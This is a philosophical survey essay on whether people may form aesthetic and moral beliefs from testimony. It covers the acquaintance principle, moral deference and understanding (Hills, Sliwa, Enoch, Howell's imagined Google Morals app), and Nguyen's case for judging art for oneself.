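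Conceptual art raises the opposite problem, because looking at it may add little. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is an ordinary urinal that he presented as a work of art. Louise Hanson argues that people can judge the artistic value of such works from a description. Sauchelli's first reply is that many of these judgments aren't aesthetic. A reader can learn from a reliable book that *Fountain* is a seminal work, just as he can with the *Mona Lisa*, and no sensible version of the principle forbids it.

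His second reply is that if a work consists at least partly of an idea, an accurate statement of that idea may be an adequate surrogate for the work, as a translation may be for a novel. Hanson objects that if *Fountain* were an idea, it would survive the destruction of the object, and that it would be hard to explain why people buy and visit the objects. Sauchelli points out that the original urinal is gone and Duchamp replaced it with others, apparently without creating a new work each time. He suggests that the work could combine an idea with a type of object, which would also explain why people care about the objects.

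Sauchelli successfully defends the principle against the claim that conceptual art refutes it, but his defence narrows the principle's scope. Critics often judge artistic value, including originality and importance, and on his account people may accept many of those verdicts without seeing the work. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics' *Acquaintance Principle* (2018) raises another worry, about counting descriptions as surrogates for the work. Defenders of the principle wanted to capture qualities that emerge from a unique combination of elements in the work, and a description loses those qualities. Sauchelli can answer that he admits descriptions only for works that are themselves partly verbal.

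### "Guernica is harrowing, but I haven't seen it"

Pessimists can also appeal to the way people talk. The remark about *Guernica* sounds wrong, and a natural explanation is that the speaker had no right to the belief.

The oddness extends beyond art. Franzén (2018), in *Aesthetic Evaluation and First-Hand Experience*, finds it when someone praises a sunrise they haven't seen, or calls a restaurant's lobster rolls tasty without having tried one. But people can say without oddness that Barack Obama's car is black but they haven't seen it, or that arsenic is poisonous but they have never tasted it. Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, observes that a speaker who says the lobster rolls are *not* tasty also seems to have tried them, whereas no one infers this from "If the lobster rolls are tasty, we should eat there." Anand and Korotkova, in *Acquaintance content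 and obviation*, call expressions that remove the suggestion of experience "obviators". A good explanation of the oddness should account for all these patterns.

Robson (2015), in *Norms of Belief and Norms of Assertion in Aesthetics*, offers an explanation that suits optimists. He compares the speaker to a forger because, by calling *Guernica* harrowing, she presents someone else's critical judgment as her own. On this account, her words carry a misleading implicature, a suggestion that listeners take from them although she doesn't state it. She may believe that the painting is harrowing, but she shouldn't take credit for the judgment.

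This explanation faces a difficulty because speakers can normally cancel an implicature. If someone answers a party invitation with "I have to work", she suggests that she isn't coming, but she can cancel the suggestion by adding "but I'll come anyway". When a speaker praises *Guernica* and admits that she hasn't seen it, however, the admission makes her remark sound very strange, even though it should cancel any suggestion that she is taking credit for something.

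Jennifer Lackey's explanation avoids this difficulty because it rests on a norm of assertion, which a speaker can't cancel. She holds that in some settings people shouldn't assert what they know only from an isolated second-hand report, even if they are entitled to believe it. An example would be a specialist who announces a diagnosis on a colleague's word and can't answer any questions about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics dispute her examples from outside aesthetics, and her norm would require changes to some prominent theories of assertion. She would also have to explain why nobody objects to an isolated second-hand report about the colour of a car. Collins (2021), in *A norm of aesthetic assertion and its semantic (in)significance*, draws on a reading of Kant to propose a norm that applies only to aesthetic assertion. This norm doesn't cover reports about the colour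 of a car, but it leaves open why aesthetic assertion should have its own norm.

Ninan's 2014 explanation helps pessimists most. It combines the claim that people should assert only what they know with the claim that aesthetic knowledge requires experience. "*Guernica* is harrowing, but I haven't seen it" would then be odd in the same way as "The cat is on the mat, but I don't know that it is." This explains why speakers can't cancel the suggestion that they have had the experience. It also explains why that suggestion disappears after "if", where the speaker doesn't assert that the lobster rolls are tasty.

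Franzén objects that people can comfortably say they are certain that the lobster rolls are tasty although they haven't tried them, or convinced that St Mark's Basilica is beautiful although they haven't seen it. If nobody could know such things without experience, this confidence should sound unreasonable, but it doesn't. Ninan had tentatively suggested that "tasty" might mean something like "disposed to give me pleasure if I taste it". But as he recognised, people can know that a vase is fragile without hitting it, so it is unclear why they couldn't know that a food would please them before tasting it. Ninan (2024) defends a different account, which traces the requirement of experience to what speakers express when they use words such as "delicious".

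Franzén's own explanation is also of this kind. He argues that calling a building beautiful expresses a feeling about it, much as making a promise expresses an intention, and that no one can have this feeling about a building she has never encountered in any form. Someone who calls it beautiful anyway is then insincere, like someone who promises without the intention. This fits Mary Mothersill's observation that we feel as though a person has lied to us if he praises a film and turns out not to have seen it. It also fits the remarks about certainty, because a person who says she is certain reports a belief and doesn't express the feeling.

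The wine critic who no longer enjoys wine is a problem for Franzén. If she tells a customer that a Burgundy is excellent, she has no feeling of liking to express, but the customer would hardly accuse her of lying. He would feel deceived, though, if he found out she had never tasted it. So listeners may expect experience even where they don't expect the feeling. Franzén could say that professional verdicts express beliefs, but he would then need to explain why the critic must have tasted the wine.

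The remarks about certainty are the most important evidence for Evelyn's case. People object when someone asserts without qualification that an unseen building is beautiful, but not when she says she is convinced that it is. This suggests that the *Guernica* remark is odd because of what it asserts outright, and it gives pessimists little reason to think that Evelyn can't know, or isn't entitled to believe, that the film is great.

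All of this relies on philosophers' and linguists' sense of what sounds odd, and other people may react differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, experimental work discussed by James Andow in 2019 suggests that ordinary people are more sceptical than most philosophers about both testimony and aesthetic judgment in general. If so, someone who thinks that Evelyn shouldn't believe the editor may not be applying a special rule about art. To support such a rule, researchers would have to find that people distrust second-hand opinions about beauty more than second-hand reports on other subjects, and more than first-hand opinions about beauty. Robson adds that people are poor judges of where their aesthetic opinions come from, and that they seem to rely on testimony more than they realise. What they say about their reluctance to defer may therefore not match what they do.

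### Having a child and other transformative experiences

The philosopher L. A. Paul has made a related claim about major life choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and that also change what she cares about. One of her main examples is having a first child. Like Mary in the black-and-white room, a person without children doesn't know what having one will be like for her.

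Paul argues that this is a problem for a common way of deciding, in which people imagine what each option would be like, judge how good it would be for them, and choose the better one. She thinks that someone who can't know what being a parent would be like for her can't assign it a subjective value, which is the value she would find in living through it, and so has nothing to compare with the value of remaining childless. Paul concludes that people can't rationally decide in this way, not that it is irrational to have children. She suggests that they might instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

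An obvious reply is that people who have had children can report how it went. Elizabeth Harman and other critics argue that a person can learn from testimony how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Someone who has never been tortured knows that it would be terrible. Like Budd's point about green, this reply separates knowing that something is good from knowing the particular character of its goodness.

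Paul can answer that people differ more in their responses to parenthood than in their responses to torture. A survey might show that most parents are glad they had children, but the person deciding wants to know whether she would be. This weakens the testimony as evidence but doesn't make it worthless. She can give more weight to parents who resemble her in temperament and circumstances, as a reader does with friends who share her taste in novels.

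A more serious difficulty is that the experience changes the people who report on it. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire and whose friends have all done so and recommend it. The friends may be sincere, but they now have a vampire's preferences. Parents' reports raise the same question in a milder form. They may be good evidence that someone will be glad she had a child, but she still has to decide how much that should matter to her now, before she has the preferences by which she would judge it.

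## Moral deference and moral understanding

A juror can conclude from witnesses' testimony that an assault was vicious, and someone who reads about a massacre on another continent can condemn it. Neither was there, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them from judging. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem?* considers a moral version of the acquaintance principle and rejects it because people regularly and properly judge acts from descriptions. If the juror had been present, she might know more about what happened, but she would not have perceived the wrongness of the assault the way a viewer perceives the grace of a painted line.

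People are uneasy when someone accepts a moral verdict on another person's word. A lack of experience can't fully explain this unease, so philosophers have looked for other explanations. Most concern something the person who defers fails to understand or feel.

### Pure moral deference

Much of the debate concerns a case of Hills's, which *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) quotes and criticises. Eleanor likes meat, but it has lately occurred to her that eating it may be morally questionable. Instead of thinking the question through, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor has good reason to trust this friend's judgment in general, so she accepts the answer.

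If the friend is a vet who knows how much pain pigs can feel, Eleanor may be relying on her only for the facts. *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (Fileva 2022) credits Sarah McGrath with the term "impure" for this kind of moral deference, in which one person relies on another only because the other has much more non-moral information. In pure moral deference, a person accepts a moral verdict on someone's word even though both may know the same non-moral facts. Few philosophers object to the impure kind. Nobody minds if Jenny believes a friend who tells her that ten dollars will buy five mosquito nets, but people hesitate if she believes on the friend's word alone that she morally ought to give the ten dollars.

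Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, divides pure moral deference further. Suppose a man asks his priest whether to lie when his parents ask if they were good parents. He already believes that he shouldn't lie and that he should honour his parents, and he wants to know which matters more here. The priest is weighing the man's own values for him. Asking the priest what to value in the first place is more troubling. Howell also points out that whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains the belief, not on what first prompted it. If the friend's remark leads Eleanor to see for herself what is bad about eating meat, and that is now why she believes it is wrong, she is no longer deferring.

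### Hills's account of moral understanding

If Eleanor's friend is right and reliable, Eleanor seems to gain knowledge by believing her, so it is puzzling that anyone would object. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers the reply that there is no moral knowledge to gain. She answers that people who accepted this ought to stop making moral judgments altogether, whereas those who object to Eleanor's deference want her to make up her own mind. Another reply is that Eleanor can't know a moral claim unless she grasps the reasons for it, but a person can understand and believe that a remark was unkind without knowing what made it so. In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) argues that every major theory of how testimony justifies belief applies equally to moral testimony.

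Hills therefore accepts that Eleanor may gain knowledge, and argues that she needs something else, namely moral understanding. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because it makes animals suffer greatly for the sake of a small pleasure. To understand why it is wrong, Eleanor must believe this, and in suitable circumstances she must be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
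2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as wearing fur, from the corresponding facts;
5. give suffering as the reason when someone tells her only that eating meat is wrong;
6. give the right reason when someone tells her only that wearing fur is wrong.

Hills thinks people usually have to acquire these abilities by practice, much as they learn to swim, so the friend can't simply pass them on. Understanding also requires truth, so if eating meat is permissible, nobody understands why it is wrong, however well they argue that it is.

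One benefit of understanding is that it helps a person judge correctly in new situations. Hills puts more weight on its connection with what philosophers call moral worth. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one because it is his duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Both do the right thing, but only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him that it was right. His motives may be good, but he isn't responding to whatever makes it right, such as the customer's claim to the money. The argument runs as follows:

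1. A right act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, she must understand why the act is right.
3. Pure testimony doesn't normally give her that understanding.
4. So right acts that rest on pure testimony normally lack moral worth.

She makes a parallel claim that a virtuous person is directly sensitive to moral reasons and uses her own understanding to decide what to do, so she seldom relies on someone else's sensitivity.

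Howell objects to the second step. Suppose two children learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. If Sally now knows that lying is wrong, that fact can be her reason, and where she learned it doesn't matter. Hills can reply that lying is wrong because of some further feature, such as that it deceives someone who trusts the speaker, and Sally may not know this. Whether Sally deserves full credit depends on whether moral worth requires responding to the underlying features or only to the wrongness itself, and philosophers disagree about this.

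Other critics reject the third step. Sliwa notes that a speaker can easily say why an act is wrong, for instance because it is cruel. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that listeners always use some background knowledge to interpret what they hear, and that when this knowledge contributes enough, testimony can be a source of understanding. These points seem right about testimony in general, but they don't help Eleanor, whose friend gave no reasons. Even if the friend had mentioned suffering, Eleanor might have repeated the explanation without being able to apply it to fur.

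A more damaging reply accepts the argument but questions what follows from it. According to *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), the fact that testimony gives knowledge without understanding may show that relying on it is less than ideal, but not that relying on it is bad or that people would do better to disregard it. If Eleanor ignores her friend, she loses the knowledge and gains no understanding. Hills, quoted in Fritz's *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, answers that testimony is a "rival basis" for belief, which is worthless at best and at worst makes a person less likely to end up believing for the right reasons. But this is partly a prediction about how people behave after they defer, and Eleanor might as easily become curious about why her friend was so sure.

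Hills doesn't think everyone should imitate the virtuous person. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one may do better not to start. Similarly, some people should try to develop their moral understanding by using it, while others would do better to find a good adviser and follow his advice. She thinks trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal, but not always unacceptable.

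### Sliwa on moral advice

Sliwa thinks that cases like Eleanor's make moral deference look more exotic than it is. In one of her everyday cases, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and both families have offered money. Sara's family is less wealthy and will cover less than half the cost. The couple ask a friend whose judgment they trust whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents for a larger share. They may already know that Tom's parents would happily pay, but they rely on the friend's moral judgment about whether it would be reasonable to ask.

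It seems sensible for them to defer, because they would have to cover any shortfall themselves and so have an interest in believing that the request is fair. In other cases a person defers because someone else is better at recognising a certain kind of wrong. Hills describes Karen Jones's example of a man, Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at spotting it except in flagrant cases. Jones thinks he should accept the word of women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see it himself.

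Hills distinguishes taking advice from deferring. Someone who takes advice uses what she hears to guide her own reflection and decides on its merits whether to accept it. Sliwa replies that Tom and Sara may need to avoid further reflection. They asked the friend because they didn't trust themselves to be impartial, and if they reopen the question they may argue themselves into the answer that saves them money. This is a good reply, because if the couple treat the friend's opinion only as material for their own reasoning, they lose the protection against bias that they went to her for.

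Sliwa also has to explain why other cases seem so disturbing. In one, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake, can't decide whether to save the child at the cost of his expensive new suit, and telephones a friend for guidance. Sliwa argues that we are shocked because Sam doesn't already know the answer. Since he doesn't, he should ask, just as a severely colour-blind person should ask about colours. Eleanor's question, by contrast, divides thoughtful people. If she had asked a different reliable friend, she might have formed the opposite belief. Similarly, if distinguished experts disagree about whether a man's Monet is a forgery, he can't settle the matter by picking one of them. Sliwa adds that some people ask for moral advice so that they can blame the adviser later.

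Fileva suspects a dilemma. If deference is a problem on easy questions because of ignorance and on hard ones because of controversy, it isn't clear when Sliwa thinks it is acceptable. The wedding case seems to answer this, because the couple's question, like many everyday moral questions, is neither obvious nor publicly disputed.

Another of Fileva's points is harder to answer. People can let a friend calculate the tip in a restaurant for convenience, even when they could do it themselves. A skydiver can let a reliable colleague pack her parachute so that she can have a longer lunch. But if Eleanor could work out the ethics of eating meat in an afternoon, and asked her friend only because she wanted to go swimming instead, many people would think less of her. She isn't unusually ignorant or looking for someone to blame, and high stakes don't explain the difference, since the stakes are high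 for the skydiver too.

Fileva concludes that moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent". A person needs a reason to defer on a moral question, and convenience is not enough, though it often is on other questions. This moderate pessimism is compatible with most of Sliwa's examples, since Tom, Sara and Peter all have good reasons to ask.

### Enoch's argument from the risk of wrongdoing

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch offers a more general reason to defer. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If someone else is a better judge of a moral question, this duty can make deferring to her permissible and admirable, and sometimes required. In Enoch's example, as Fritz describes it, Enoch's judgments about military action are easily swayed by emotion, while a colleague's are more careful. They have often disagreed at first about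 whether an action was permissible, and over time Enoch has come round to the colleague's view.

Suppose, to illustrate the argument, that Enoch misjudges 30 percent of military actions and his colleague misjudges 10 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 cases, they will on average both be right in 63 and both be wrong in 3. They will disagree in the other 34, with the colleague right in 27 and Enoch in 7. If Enoch sides with the colleague whenever they disagree, he loses 7 correct verdicts and gains 27, which reduces his mistakes from 30 to 10. In a new disagreement, the colleague has a 27 in 34 chance of being right, or about 79 percent. Enoch may be confident in his own view, but if he acts on it, he knowingly takes the larger risk of supporting something wrong.

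Error rates alone don't determine whether Enoch should defer if some mistakes are much worse than others. In a variant of the example, Enoch's 30 mistakes all consist in opposing just wars, the colleague's 10 all consist in supporting unjust ones, and each of the colleague's mistakes is five times as bad as each of Enoch's. Enoch's mistakes then add up to 30 units of harm and the colleague's to 50, so Enoch shouldn't defer even though the colleague is right more often. This doesn't refute the argument, because other things are no longer equal, but it shows that an adviser's overall accuracy may not be what a person most needs to know.

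A pessimist might accept that Enoch should act on his colleague's verdict but deny that he should believe it, just as Howell can wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any opinion about which looks best. Enoch could also become less sure of his own view. Fritz argues that the most plausible forms of pessimism count against adopting another person's moral belief, but not against losing confidence in one's own or suspending judgment. A pessimist who takes this view has conceded most of what Enoch wanted, since the people who might die in an unjust war have a strong interest in what he supports and very little in how he came to support it.

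### Google Morals

Enoch's argument shows at most that moral deference is often right. It doesn't explain why deference should ever seem wrong, and doubts about the adviser are an obvious possible explanation. Howell tries to remove those doubts by imagining Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions, such as whether the user may eat a steak. He stipulates that users know the app is reliable. They needn't wonder whether it is mistaken or trying to manipulate them, nor do they have to pick a moral expert from among people who disagree. He thinks something would still be amiss with people who simply deferred to it.

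He supports this with a case in which the adviser is one's earlier self. If a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably trust his earlier self. But if he has forgotten his moral views and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems problematic for him to readopt that belief on that basis, even though he has no special reason to think his earlier self was lying or incompetent.

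These cases isolate a worry about the person who defers that would remain even if the adviser were perfect. Their strength as evidence depends on whether people can really imagine a perfect adviser. Mark Heller suggested to Howell that observers may distrust moral deference because they know how much people disagree and can't tell who the experts are. Howell answers that the unease remains when he stipulates that the adviser is an expert. But a stipulation doesn't necessarily change a habit of suspicion, so some of the unease about Google Morals may still be ordinary doubt about the adviser.

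Howell doesn't think a lack of understanding explains the rest of what seems wrong with moral deference. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google basic questions, such as whether unnecessary pain is bad, and can then explain and extend the answers as well as anyone. Ursula has no theories and is poor at giving reasons, but she reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it. Urkel seems to have the abilities on Hills's list and Ursula lacks several of them, yet Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel is missing.

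One might instead say that Ursula understands morality in her own way. Sliwa's later paper *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow to account for the importance of first-personal experience. On that view, Ursula presumably has a good deal of understanding. People can agree that she has something valuable but disagree about whether to call it understanding.

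### Explanations from virtue, feeling and autonomy

Howell's own explanation is that beliefs held by deference are cut off from the rest of a person's character. A generous person believes that she should give, is inclined to give, feels glad about it, and connects it with her other beliefs, and each of these reinforces the others. Someone who learns from Google Morals that she should give away much of her money may feel no inclination to do so. She may also fail to notice that the only good reasons for her new belief count against some of her old ones. Howell faults the person and not the act of deferring, which he thinks may often be the right thing to do.

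Hills replies that a belief accepted on testimony may fit well with a person's other beliefs, and that the person's own intuitions may not. Someone might "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else she thinks. A person can also integrate a belief with her others later, so accepting a true belief on trust might be the first step.

Other philosophers emphasize feeling. In *Moral Deference*, Enoch suggests that the emotions accompanying moral judgments respond to the features that make an act right or wrong, not to the bare fact that it is right or wrong. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling*, appeals to the connection between moral judgments and desire-like attitudes. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem?* explains that, on his view, sentiments such as anger and blame depend on awareness of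 what someone did, so they are difficult or impossible to form from pure testimony. If a friend says only that a neighbour has done something terrible, the listener may believe it but have nothing in particular to be angry about.

Another explanation is that people who defer give up their autonomy. Howell doubts this, since someone can freely choose to consult an adviser and can still ignore the answer. Fileva calls this indirect autonomy. She thinks that if reasoning directly for oneself is what matters, we need an explanation of why it matters so much more for moral questions than for others.

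Fileva rejects all of these explanations, and Hills's too, by comparing people who defer with people who rely on their own hunches. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a man in front of it to save the five. They find it very hard to explain the difference. They lack understanding, and they exercise only indirect autonomy because they are deferring to their own intuitions, but few philosophers object. Someone may also judge on good grounds that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without being upset by it. None of these people judges as a perfectly wise and virtuous person would. Fileva infers that the trouble with deference is that people rely on someone else's understanding or feeling, not that they lack their own.

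Her examples don't rule out a combined explanation. The people who judge the trolley cases have an intuitive reaction of their own, and the person who is unmoved by the disaster can give reasons, but Eleanor has neither. So perhaps a moral belief is acceptable if it rests on either understanding or feeling, and deference is suspect because it can leave a person with neither. A defender of this view would still have to explain why either one is enough.

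Fileva argues instead that people in modern Western societies regard moral truth as something to discover with everyone's help, and that they expect every competent adult to take part, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. She calls this collective moral governance. People leave physics to physicists because they don't think it would progress faster if everyone contributed an opinion. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, two soldiers refuse to consider whether the king's war is just, because they think the king will bear the blame if it isn't. On Fileva's view, they are failing to do their part because they decline to form a moral opinion, even though they aren't deferring to the king's.

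She mainly means this to describe why people in such societies are uneasy about moral deference. Traditional and religious communities may divide the work differently and expect ordinary members to follow a sacred text or an elder. But she also thinks the more inclusive practice is better. A society that pressures adults to defer threatens their dignity, and a moral authority may turn out to be selfish or bad. Even a wise one can't take every perspective into account. If everyone in a town adopts the same adviser's opinions, nobody is in a position to notice the adviser's mistakes.

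This explains the difference between moral questions and restaurant tips well, but it has trouble with Google Morals. If everyone knows that the app is reliable, the community gains little from consulting everyone's judgment, yet Howell is still uneasy about deferring to it. Fileva could say that people learned to distrust deference in a world without such an app and still distrust it when they no longer need to. She could also appeal to dignity, but then her explanation would depend partly on what deference does to the individual, like the explanations she rejects.

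### Whether one explanation covers art and morals

Hills has extended her account to art. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem?* reports that her 2022 work describes aesthetic understanding as a set of abilities for connecting aesthetic judgments with the reasons for them. People develop these abilities by practice and don't get them from pure testimony. On her account, aesthetic understanding is necessary for aesthetic virtue, which is an orientation of the whole person towards aesthetic values, and for aesthetically worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the right aesthetic reasons. Someone who takes an editor's word that *Citizen Kane* is great would therefore lack aesthetic understanding, as Eleanor lacks moral understanding.

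The extension offers a reason for the acquaintance principle, which Wollheim largely took for granted. If good aesthetic judgment requires grasping what makes a work good, and people can grasp this only by experiencing the work, then experience matters because understanding does. Experience would then matter less in morals, because a juror can grasp what was wrong with an assault from a good description of it.

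*Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem?* objects that the extension relies on ideas that are much weaker outside ethics. Philosophers have long thought virtue central to morality, and having a good moral character comes close to being a good person. Few philosophers discuss aesthetic virtue, and poor taste doesn't make someone a worse person. If it doesn't matter much whether someone's choice of film has aesthetic worth, the lack of such worth can hardly explain a strong objection to deferring. The paper also raises the concern that Hills may give too little weight to experience and appreciation. Someone who uses these to explain what is wrong with deferring would say that a person who never hears a requiem misses more than the reasons why it is good.

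Fletcher meant the explanation from the start to cover several kinds of judgment, including judgments about what is good for a person. It handles the role of experience more naturally, because people usually have to encounter a work, or a good copy of it, to have feelings about it. But it has difficulty with the parent who doesn't appreciate rap but believes a music professor that it is worthwhile. According to *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem?*, Fletcher thinks that people are under pressure to keep such beliefs in line with their feelings, because a mismatch would be incoherent. The parent's belief and feelings don't match, yet the parent seems perfectly reasonable.

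The fact that both subjects involve norms or values is also not enough to explain why deference seems odd in them. Fletcher points out that people can defer about the norms of a language without oddness. A foreigner who learns from a native speaker that a phrase is ungrammatical can stop using it and think no more about it.

In both art and morals, deference seems more reasonable when other people have to live with the result, a pattern these explanations tend to overlook. Relying on art historians' advice about a Turner seemed reasonable for the museum director, who was buying for the public, but not for the rich man, who wanted it for his own bedroom. Enoch's deference to his colleague likewise seems most reasonable because other people's lives depend on the verdict. This pattern doesn't explain why deference ever seems odd, but it suggests that the oddness mostly concerns what people owe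 to themselves or to their own development, and that other people's interests can outweigh it.

### What Eleanor can do with the verdict

If Eleanor's friend was right and Eleanor gives up meat, any animals she spares benefit just as much as if she had worked out the ethics herself. Sliwa and Enoch are right that this counts heavily in favour of listening to a good adviser, and nothing in Hills's or Howell's arguments shows otherwise.

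But if someone asks Eleanor why eating meat is wrong, she can only mention her friend. And when a café offers her an omelette made with eggs from a battery farm, she can't work out from her friend's verdict whether to eat it, because the verdict fits more than one explanation. Eating the omelette is probably wrong too if meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer, but it may be acceptable if meat is wrong only because it involves killing animals for food.

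With Google Morals on her phone, Eleanor could ask every time and perhaps never act wrongly in such matters. But Howell concedes that even someone who consults the app as often as possible needs a fairly sophisticated moral sense to recognise a moral question. Someone who understood why eating meat is wrong would have some reason to wonder about eggs, while Eleanor, who knows only that eating meat is wrong, might order the omelette without asking.

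## The value of judging for oneself, and how deference can help a learner

Suppose Eleanor's phone also had an app that gave a perfectly reliable verdict on every film, novel and album. If she only looked up the verdicts, she would never be wrong about what was good, but she would miss most of what people want from art. Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, argues that this kind of loss explains why deference about art seems wrong. On his view, Evelyn can learn from the editor that *Citizen Kane* is great, but learning it this way defeats the purpose of engaging with art.

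### The runner who takes a taxi

Nguyen starts from a puzzle. People who care about art seem to want to judge it correctly, in which case they ought to defer to the best judges, but they are unwilling to. Some philosophers conclude that judgments of art only express personal responses and can't be correct. Nguyen thinks they can be correct, and explains the unwillingness in another way:

1. When people appreciate art, they try to judge it correctly.
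2. What chiefly makes appreciation valuable is the activity of trying to judge correctly, not having a correct judgment at the end.
3. Someone who takes over another person's verdict gets a judgment without going through that activity.
4. So someone who defers instead of appreciating a work for herself misses most of the value of appreciation.

The way people engage with art supports the first premise. They rewatch films to catch details they missed, and they expect each other to give reasons. They also keep examining a work after finding an interpretation they like, even though they may discover a flaw that spoils their enjoyment. They would have no reason to do this if they only wanted to be pleased.

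Games show how both premises can be true, even though they may seem to conflict. When Nguyen and his spouse play board games, each tries to win, yet neither reads strategy guides alone, because a one-sided contest would be dull. He calls this striving play, which means trying to win for the sake of the struggle. Similarly, a marathon runner tries to reach the finish line but doesn't take a taxi there, and a mystery reader tries to identify the culprit but doesn't skip to the last page.

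Players still have to try to win, or there would be no struggle to enjoy. Viewers of art likewise have to try to be correct, because if they could say whatever they liked about a painting, they would have no reason to study it closely. Nguyen also says he would be sad if literary scholars published an analysis of Joyce's *Ulysses* that settled every debate about it, and that he wouldn't want to read it. That reaction would be strange if he mainly valued correct judgments.

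This demand for independence differs from the acquaintance principle. Nguyen imagines Brandon, who goes round every museum with an audio tour. Brandon looks at each painting the guide mentions, finds each detail, and accepts the guide's judgment only once he can see the relevant qualities for himself. But he never looks for anything else or forms an opinion without a guide. Kate thinks hard about every film she sees, but she sometimes declares a new film boring because the studio's earlier ones were. Kate seems to have the better life with art, even though she breaks the acquaintance principle and Brandon satisfies it.

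The argument would also explain why Kant's man may let a hundred people who disagree with him make him doubt his dislike of a building, but may not let them settle the matter. Doubt gives him a reason to look again, which he wouldn't need to do if other people's opinions could settle the question. Nguyen thinks people have adopted the combination of rules that keeps them looking.

### Whether a verdict ends the activity

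In Nguyen and Friend's exchange, *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Stacie Friend agrees that the purpose of the practice is appreciation, but she denies that people have to reverse their usual motives to pursue it, as players do in games. Comparing the runner with the filmgoer supports her view. A taxi would take the runner to the same finish line, but the editor's verdict doesn't bring Evelyn to an appreciation of the film. If Evelyn wants to appreciate it, she has an ordinary reason to watch it, and trying to see it accurately is part of appreciating it, so she doesn't need to treat a correct verdict as an artificial goal.

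This simpler account keeps much of what is attractive in Nguyen's, since a verdict alone still wouldn't give Evelyn what she wants. But on this account it is harder to see what is wrong with believing the editor before watching the film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who defer have the same opportunities to engage with a work as people who suspend judgment first.

Riggle raises a similar objection in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*. If the value of art lies in engaging with it, then believing that a film is good means believing that it is worth engaging with, and this belief should lead people to see it. So the value of engagement seems to support a rule that permits deference just as well as a rule that forbids it.

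Evelyn learns almost nothing from the editor's verdict about how the film works or why it is great. The verdict resembles the caption to a chess problem, which states that White can force mate in three moves but leaves solvers the whole problem to solve. The comparison with a mystery novel is therefore misleading, because the last page of a mystery gives away what the reader was trying to work out.

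Nguyen partly anticipates this by distinguishing uses of testimony that lead to more engagement from uses that end it. Suppose two friends disagree about the animated film *Paprika*, and one tries to settle the dispute by pointing out that 83 percent of the critics on Rotten Tomatoes liked it. He has cut the conversation short and learned nothing about the film. If he had read some good reviews and watched it again with them in mind, nobody would object. That seems right, but it implies that the fault lies in ceasing to look, and Evelyn can believe the editor and still keep looking.

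Another objection concerns the value of independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nguyen sometimes seems to treat independent judgment as the best means to prolonged engagement, which would make its value only instrumental. People would then have no reason to insist on it when something else worked better. Riggle points out that good audio tours show visitors much that they would otherwise overlook, so Brandon may be getting plenty of high-quality engagement.

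Nguyen can answer that choosing where to look is part of the engagement he values, not just a way of getting more of it. He says people pay attention differently, and involve themselves more fully in an investigation, when they have to guide it themselves. This is plausible for someone who knows how to look at paintings, but less so for a first-time visitor, who may wander past most of them.

### Taste as part of who one is

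Some philosophers think that deference threatens a person's authenticity. In *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Authenticity*, Bräuer asks why it seems problematic to believe that *The Velvet Underground & Nico* is an amazing album solely because an honest and competent critic says so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his answer: people are attached, for better or worse, to an ideal of living in a way that is true to themselves and doesn't imitate anyone else, and an opinion of the album taken from a critic doesn't reflect who they are.

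Riggle also claims that some of a person's aesthetic beliefs are part of her sense of self. Someone who loves Impressionist painting might be deeply troubled to wake up one morning no longer believing it is excellent. Such beliefs also guide her to other things she may love and to people who share her taste. If she simply collected other people's opinions, she would lose this, however much she enjoyed pursuing what they recommended.

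The usual reply is that taste changes all the time, and that few people would want to keep the attachments they had as children. Nguyen describes being happy with TV dinners and fast food until he travelled with a friend who introduced him to more interesting cooking. When he returned to his small town, he enjoyed much less of the food there, but he thinks his life with food had improved.

A defender of authenticity can say that what matters is how taste changes. Nguyen's friend got him to try new food, and he came to like it by tasting it himself, whereas someone who gives up a favourite band because critics sneer at it has changed only what she says and perhaps what she believes. The distinction is reasonable, and it identifies a real danger for people who are easily embarrassed. But it doesn't apply to Evelyn, who has no view of *Citizen Kane* to give up. She can believe that the film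 is great without pretending that the belief reflects her own taste.

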